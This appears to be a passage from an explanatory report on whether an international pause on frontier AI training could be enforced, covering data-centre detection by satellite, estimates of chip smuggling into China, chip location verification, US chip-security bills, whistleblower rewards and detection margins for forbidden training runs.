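Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the data centres housing 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. Newer sources give higher figures. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the share at 26 per cent at the end of March, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44 per cent, across 86 sites, by September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46 per cent for 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

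Epoch AI's researchers find most data centres through news, company announcements and satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need a permit, and the application may give the number of generators and the building plans. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the site because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

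Similar methods work in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The researchers used satellite images, company disclosures and data on which chips Huawei had available. Their power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real figure could be between about 120 and 240 megawatts. That is precise enough to show that a large data centre exists, but inspectors would have to go inside to discover that 10,000 chips had gone missing.

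The 54 per cent that Epoch AI has not located is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites and says that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share. Some larger ones are hard to recognise even though nobody is concealing them. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. A government with inspectors, tax records and the power to demand answers should find considerably more than a research group working from public sources.

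However, if governments declared a pause without tracking chip production, new chips could go missing faster than any such search found them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for.

### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can track chips after they leave the factory.

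Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected cases. They assumed that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the quantity each sold, then added chips that buyers had imported without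 a middleman. This gave about 700,000.

Other estimates are broadly compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference. Comparing both countries' records can expose a suspicious flow, but it doesn't identify who bought the servers or where they are housed.

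In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged people at the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. Most such allegations have not been proved in court, but some smaller cases have ended in guilty pleas. One plea deal, involving a company called Hao Global, covered 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

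Chips can be hard to trace even when their seller looks for them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's staff accounted for equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been smuggled, or they might have been in storage or somewhere the staff didn't visit. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

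Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, which may have customers of their own.

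Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, denied that the company had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, but that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after it blocked some shipment inspections (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). The Justice Department is also investigating. Representative Brian Mast, who had heard the general counsel testify the day before, thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

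Even a 3 per cent leak could matter for a pause, because 660,000 H100s in one place could repeat the largest known training run in about 22 days. But the smuggled chips are scattered. Sellers described orders of a few hundred at a time, though some shipments have contained 10,000, enough to fill a data centre.

The export controls are also much weaker than a treaty would be. They never required a worldwide register, the agency that enforces them has very little money, and reselling restricted chips inside China is legal. Under a treaty that China had joined, those sales would be illegal and the buyers would have to declare what they owned. But the treaty would have to cover the chips already in China when it took effect, and people who had bought them secretly might not declare them. The Chinese government could also leave them off the register if it wanted to cheat.

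### Chips that prove where they are

A chip could help by proving its own location. In the method described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip answers with a coded reply that only that chip could produce, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

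*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away and can't be in mainland China. Real signals take indirect routes through cables and equipment, so the chip is usually much closer than that.

Engineers have already demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 that a chip's reply time can be used to check its location. The method is better at clearing honest owners than at finding dishonest ones, because a slow reply could mean a distant chip or a congested network, and a chip that doesn't answer could be smuggled, broken or switched off. Inspectors would at least know which owner to question about a chip that didn't answer. The method is too imprecise to show which building a chip is in. That is good enough for export controls, which mainly concern countries, but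 inspectors enforcing a pause would need to confirm that chips are in particular monitored buildings.

Congress is close to requiring something like this. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 0 to pass the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the version it passed did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let some existing business practices count as security measures.

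In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would now have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Two companion bills would block sales of Nvidia's better chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict more chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law by 5 December.

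Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. In the week of the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips for US government audits. The speed of Nvidia's change suggests that at least some of the obstacles were commercial.

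Even if the bill passes, it would cover only exported chips. According to Epoch AI's customs research, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If a pause involved other countries tracking their chips, the United States would have to track its own as well.

### Whistleblowers, suppliers and accounts

Most knowledge of chip smuggling comes from people and documents. Reporters found sellers by asking for prices, and a 2024 investigation found more than 70 online. A broker described a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found signs of diverted chips in six months of government records and trade data. It considers its findings almost certainly an underestimate because it counted only chips named in the available records.

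The US Senate has passed a bill to pay people who report chip smuggling. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of it. The bill would also forbid employers to punish informants and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It still needs House approval.

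Informants are more useful for finding large projects than small ones. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, while a small site employs few people and may attract no local attention. Smugglers also have to advertise, at least quietly, to find customers. A government training a forbidden model for its own use would not need to, and its employees would risk far more by reporting it than an American salesperson would by reporting smuggling.

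Several imperfect sources can still do well together. If satellites had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a site, financial records 40 per cent and informants 30 per cent, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

A competent government would try to defeat all three at once, so the real figure would be lower. These sources also differ in what they can prove. A satellite image can justify an inspection, while an invoice or a witness can show inspectors what to look for.

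Human sources are often slow. Prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants about ten months after the shipments in April and May 2025, although officials had put some deliveries on hold earlier. In ten months, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's cap. A treaty organisation could ask for an inspection with less evidence than a criminal trial requires, but it would have to act much faster than the export control system has.

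### How large the margin is

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares that figure with the number of H100s a violator would need with chips running at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Forbidden run | Time taken | H100s needed | Compared with 10,000 |
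|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the largest known) | 5 months | About 100,000 | 10 times as many |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | About 40,000 | 4 times as many |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | About 10,000 | The same |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's cap) | 1 year | About 80 | 125 times fewer |

If a violator makes no serious effort to hide, the margin for detecting a training run at today's frontier is about tenfold at the usual pace and fourfold if the run takes a year. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra points to a similar margin. Developers are also building data centres much larger than these runs need. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, nearly 150 times the number that satellites can probably detect. A violator trying to move far past the present frontier would need a site large enough to be very hard to overlook.

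A government that hides its chips well may be able to run a project with 40,000 or 100,000 chips undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out either size, so confidence that no such project exists would have to come from chip records and intelligence as much as from satellites.

The tenfold margin would also shrink as training methods improved. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, that margin would disappear in about two years, and the fourfold margin in about 15 months. The draft treaty's cap already has no margin, because a cluster of 80 H100s draws less power than many supermarkets and no known search method could reliably find it.
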